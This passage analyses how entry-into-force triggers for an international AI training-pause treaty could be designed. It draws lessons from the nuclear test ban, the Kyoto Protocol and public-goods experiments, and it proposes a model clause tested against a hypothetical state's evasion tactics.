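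The named-state trigger does best in the table because it doesn't depend on small states or compute figures. But it gives C a veto that C doesn't have under a 90%-share trigger, and it lets chips in D escape the pause.

### Share thresholds that work like lists

A state can block a compute-share trigger alone if it holds more than 1 − T of the world's compute, where T is the share the trigger requires. When one state's share is as large as A's, most values of T therefore have the same effect as naming that state in the trigger.

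| Bar | States that must join |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | None in particular |
| Above 30%, up to 88% | A |
| Above 88%, up to 92% | A and B |
| Above 92%, up to 96% | A, B and C |
| Above 96%, up to 99.9% | A, B, C and D |
| Above 99.9% | All 64 |

The same states have a veto at 60% as at 80%, so a negotiator who proposes 60% instead of 80% only seems to be offering a compromise. Raising the figure from 85% to 89% gives B a veto as well.

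At the 72% that Epoch AI's trade-based estimate gives the United States, every bar above 28% requires the United States to join.

A hidden list also changes without anyone amending the treaty. If every other state's stock grew by 23% while B's stayed the same, B would fall below a tenth of the total and lose its veto. At recent growth rates, that would take about two months. A government that wants to guarantee its rival will be bound should ask for the treaty to name that rival.

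### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. It has 179 parties, but nine of the 44 are not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

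Some negotiators proposed conditions that would have been easier to meet. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that Sweden proposed requiring forty ratifications, including those of the five recognised nuclear powers, while Japan wanted any thirty and Australia suggested sixty. Russia, China and Britain insisted that the treaty also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

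In March 1996 British diplomats suggested a criterion that named no countries. It covered states that had nuclear facilities but no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, which meant the five recognized nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. India and Israel objected that it singled them out. The neutral wording didn't hide which states it was aimed at, and a compute threshold chosen to catch one country probably wouldn't hide its target either.

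The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, then tried a list of the states that would host key stations in the treaty's monitoring network. India withdrew its stations, so a clause meant to secure its membership weakened verification instead. The final list contained 44 states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India's ambassador said India would not sign, "not now, not ever," while that formula remained, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. India argued that a treaty's entry into force may not depend on the signature of a state that rejects it.

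The list may not have caused India's refusal. India also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and its nuclear establishment was pressing for tests, which India carried out in 1998. But because India was on the list, its refusal kept the treaty from taking effect for any country.

Other listed states then waited for each other. Johnson (2018), in *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, calls this "after you" politics. China appeared to be waiting for the United States, and India for both of them, while Pakistan had made its signature depend on India's. On a visit to Beijing in October 2012, Johnson heard that China had considered ratifying first but decided against it, partly because it would lose leverage, as it thought Russia had by ratifying in 2000.

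Under any conditional pause, a state that ratifies early loses leverage, because its rivals might have made concessions in return for its ratification. The two leading powers could avoid this by ratifying on the same day, as Britain and France did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998.

Ramaker also proposed that if the required states hadn't all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications would suffice, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference to decide. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected this fallback. Johnson favours flexible rules and points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratification by any 65 states. The Clinton administration won over the US Senate in 1997 partly by warning that the United States would lose posts and influence if the convention started without it. The same warning wouldn't work on A, because if a pause began without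 A, it could keep training while its competitors stopped.

The test ban has had some success even though it isn't in force. States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But its on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect. A pause treaty with a compute trigger couldn't wait that long for inspections, because inspectors have to count chips before anyone can declare the trigger met.

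### Russia under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a two-part trigger. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first no country could block it alone, because that would have taken more than 45% of those emissions and even the United States had only about 36%.

After the United States withdrew in 2001, the remaining countries had an emissions share of about 64%, nine points more than they needed. Russia had 17.4%, so it now had a veto. More than 120 countries had ratified by early 2004, but the emissions share was still 11 points short, as *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol* reported.

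Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, argue that President Putin sought inducements by keeping others uncertain about whether Russia would ratify. In April 2002 Putin said that Russia would soon move forward, but it ratified only in November 2004. Before then, the European Union agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization if it ratified, according to BuildingGreen's *Russia Tentatively Commits to Kyoto*. Putin said the EU had "met us halfway". Alexei Moiseyev, an economist at a Moscow bank, told the environmental group Bellona that Russia had made no significant concession in the trade deal that it hadn't already planned to make.

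Bargaining explains only part of the delay. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that growth would push Russia's emissions above their 1990 level, though most economists disagreed. Russia's emissions had fallen by about 30% during the 1990s, so the treaty probably cost it little. Russia still got something in return for ratifying, even though ratifying was already in its interest.

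Russia was also easy to blame because its decision was pivotal. Deputy Foreign Minister Yury Fedotov told the cabinet that if Russia refused, "we would become the ones to blame", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Global climate treaty gets key boost from Russia*. A signatory that quietly keeps a covered share at 89% doesn't face the same pressure to cooperate.

If C openly refuses to join, only 2 more units of compute can stay outside. D has 4, so it gains a veto and can ask for something in return for joining, as Russia could under Kyoto. But a trigger based on a share of compute still lets D take C's place, whereas one that names A, B and C would fail as soon as C refused. Kyoto survived the American withdrawal because its trigger also used a share, which other states could make up. No combination of states could take A's place, so replacement is possible only among the smaller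 holders of compute.

### Why a high bar can help states commit

Economists have a simple model of these clauses. Suppose there are n identical states. A state that pauses bears a cost c, and every state gains b from each state that pauses, where

b < c < nb

A state that pauses alone gains b and loses c, which is larger, but every state gains if all n pause. A clause could require no state to pause until m states have joined, with m large enough that mb exceeds c. If m − 1 states have joined, the next one gains mb − c by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins. Once m states have joined, another would gain only b by joining and lose c, so it stays out.

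The clause therefore tends to produce a coalition of exactly m states. The other n − m states benefit without joining, and setting m equal to n prevents this free riding. But there is always a second equilibrium in which nobody joins, since a state that expects the others to refuse has no reason to join.

Without such a clause, usually only small coalitions were stable in the 1990s models of Scott Barrett and others. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why states would agree to a minimum. In their model, states first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. They agree on a minimum that sustains a coalition of some of the states, and even states that don't plan to sign may accept it. C might likewise support a 90% minimum in the negotiations because it expects to benefit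 from the pause while staying outside. Its vote for the clause would therefore be weak evidence that it will ratify.

In this model, a required state gains nothing by refusing. It can gain by holding out when the others can offer it something, as the EU did with Russia. A state may also simply prefer to have no agreement, as India apparently did. Both problems grow with the number of required states. If each state had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratified would be 94% with three states but only 41% with 44.

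### Laboratory tests

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested different participation thresholds on 196 people, mostly students, at the University of Hamburg. Participants played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players for every token put in. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If only three did, those three ended with 24 each and the fourth, who gave nothing, had 44. Before contributing, players chose whether to join an institution that would make its members give everything if enough players joined.

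| Rule | Rounds in which an institution formed | Rounds in which all four joined it | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

The differences in how often institutions formed could be due to chance, but average contributions were significantly lower when three members were enough to form one. Fewer people chose to join under this easier requirement, so it didn't produce more institutions. The fallback didn't help either, as groups whose first attempt had failed then formed an institution less often than groups that had needed only three members from the start.

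McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players vote on the minimum number of members. Seventy-two people played twenty rounds in groups of six, and after voting they decided whether to join while seeing how many others had. In half the groups, every additional member increased the benefit to all, so the best result needed all six. In the other half, members beyond the third added no further benefit.

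Coalitions formed in 85% of rounds when the best result needed all six, but in 47.5% when three were enough. In the second setting, groups chose a minimum of three in 59 rounds, and the coalition failed in 31 of them. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked it had voted for a minimum of three.

Players who blocked a coalition lost money by doing so. When all players had the same payoffs, a member of a three-person coalition earned 13.5, an outsider earned 23.5, and everyone earned 10 if no coalition formed. McEvoy and colleagues conclude that some people gave up 3.5 because they disliked seeing others gain more. A would have a stronger reason to block a pause that left B outside, because A could lose its lead as well as finding the pause unfair.

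The experiments seem to support high bars, while the test ban is evidence against them. The main difference is that every player in the experiments stood to gain if all joined, and nobody could demand something in return for joining. The players were also equals, and a failed group could try again a few minutes later. A high bar therefore makes most sense when it requires only states that would prefer a joint pause to a race, and as few of them as possible. Even in the Hamburg groups, where everyone would have gained, the unanimity rule failed in 43% of rounds.

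### Remedies that work against each other

An accuser can exploit cautious counting just by widening the range of an estimate. When A, B, C and 37 small states have joined, an accuser can block the pause by raising the high end of the estimate for the holdouts by about 2.33 units, without showing that the most likely figure is wrong. A 20% cap on the margin would limit this, but the real uncertainty about China's chips is larger than 20%.

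Duties that follow a cluster's owner can clash with the sovereignty of the country hosting it. If a company from A has a cluster in D, A may order the company to stop training while D orders it to continue. The company has to break one country's law, and D controls the building. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for the part on its own territory. That works if all three have joined, but D hasn't joined and could object, as India did.

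Early inspections make ratification less attractive. The reviewer needs them for the count, but A would have to open its data centres before knowing whether B will ever join, and would bear that burden even if B refused. Ratifying on the same day would reduce this problem for A and B, since each would open its sites only when the other did.

### A model clause

The 90% bar in the worked example already gives A and B a veto, so naming them in the trigger adds no new vetoes. It also prevents the worst false start, because the pause couldn't begin without B even if B hid all 12 of its units. The clause below therefore adds both names to a two-part trigger.

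> 1. The pause begins thirty days after the Reviewer announces that, on a single counting date, (a) States A and B had ratified, (b) at least twenty states had ratified, and (c) non-signatories held no more than a tenth of the world's AI compute.
>
> 2. The Reviewer uses its central estimate for each state and counts every chip in the state where it is located, whatever its purpose. A chip that has changed host or owner since [a date already past] counts for the signatories only if its old and new hosts and owners all belong to states that have ratified.
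>
> 3. A claim of undeclared compute changes an estimate only if it names a site or shipment and the Reviewer confirms it within sixty days.
>
> 4. Each state admits inspectors when it ratifies. A state that refuses them counts as a non-signatory. No state votes on an inspection of its own territory.
>
> 5. A signatory is responsible for all chips that it has hosted, or that its companies have owned or rented, since the date in paragraph 2, wherever those chips go.
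>
> 6. If compute outside the signatories' control stays above [15 units] for ninety days, any signatory that did not contribute to the excess may leave on four months' notice. Its departure releases the other signatories.
>
> 7. A ratification lapses after two years unless the pause has begun or the state renews it.

| Phrase | Tactic it answers | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| "States A and B" | False figures or moves that let B stay outside | B can't bind A without binding itself |
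| "at least twenty states" | Paid abstention | D has to keep 44 small states out instead of 24 |
| "no more than a tenth" | Token signatures | A, B and all 60 small states reach only 88% |
| "central estimate" | Overstating a rival | Blocking takes 4.11 extra units instead of 1.94 |
| "whatever its purpose" | Relabelling clusters as military | A holdout's military chips still count as outside |
| "changed host or owner" | Moves before the count | C and D can't get under the limit by placing 2 units in signatory states |
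| "names a site or shipment" | Accusations nobody can test | A general claim about hidden clusters in D has no effect |
| "counts as a non-signatory" | Ratifying for credit while obstructing the count | If C refuses inspectors, everyone can see who is blocking the pause |
| "wherever those chips go" | Moves after activation | A still answers for 10 units in D |
| "did not contribute" | Moving chips abroad to create a way out | A can't export 10 units and then leave early |
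| "lapses after two years" | Waiting indefinitely for a better offer | States have to decide again on current figures |

In a real treaty, the two named states would presumably be the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues call essential stakeholders. Naming China would guarantee its participation without the need for a 95% threshold, where one concealed site could decide the result. Drafters shouldn't replace the names with a criterion such as "every state with more than a tenth of the world's compute", because B could get off that list by hiding 2.22 units.

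The clause uses central estimates because it no longer needs cautious counting to keep B from staying outside. With central estimates, however, C and D could hide 2.22 of their combined 12 units and both stay out while still letting the pause begin. A and B would then stop while two smaller competitors continued. Governments that find this unacceptable could return to cautious counting, but that would make obstruction easier.

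The ban on a country voting on its own inspection departs from the draft by Scher and colleagues. In that draft, challenge inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block a search of its own sites. To compensate, the draft gives both countries all the technical body's data for their own verification. A pause treaty could include both the ban and this data sharing.

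The two-year limit also has a drawback. Finke warns that when an agreement expires on a fixed date, interested parties can focus their pressure on governments around that date. The same could happen whenever ratifications come up for renewal. The clause doesn't lower the bar when time runs out, because the Hamburg groups did no better with a fallback, and a state that expects a lower bar has a reason to wait for it.

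### A combined attack

Suppose B wants A to stop while B keeps training. Under paragraph 1, B has to ratify, so it tries to keep some of its compute out of the pause. It leaves 1.2 of its 12 units undeclared, and a month before the count it sells 2 more to a company in D with an option to buy them back. It also offers aid to small states so that the count is complete sooner. Once A has stopped, B publishes inflated estimates of D's compute, hoping for an excuse to leave.

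If A, B, C and 37 small states have ratified, the Reviewer finds 90.5 units inside and 8.3 outside. The covered share is 91.6%, so the pause begins.

The aid does no harm, because the pause it helps to start binds both A and B. The inflated estimates fail under paragraph 3 unless they name a site the Reviewer can confirm. Even if they succeeded, B couldn't use the early exit in paragraph 6, because its own sale would have contributed to the excess.

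The 2 units in D are harder to deal with. Paragraph 2 counts them as outside, and paragraph 5 holds B responsible for them. But if D's government protects the company, A can prove a breach only by finding out what the chips are doing. The compute outside the signatories' control is 9.5 units, including the units B hid, so A can't use the early exit either.

The trigger misses all 1.2 undeclared units until an inspector or an informant finds them. At the January 2026 scale, they are 180,000 H100-equivalents, and hiding them would take at least two sites of the largest size a state might conceal.

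B could therefore keep 3.2 units, or 27% of its stock, while A trains with none. It could have kept all 12 under the two-part trigger on declared figures.
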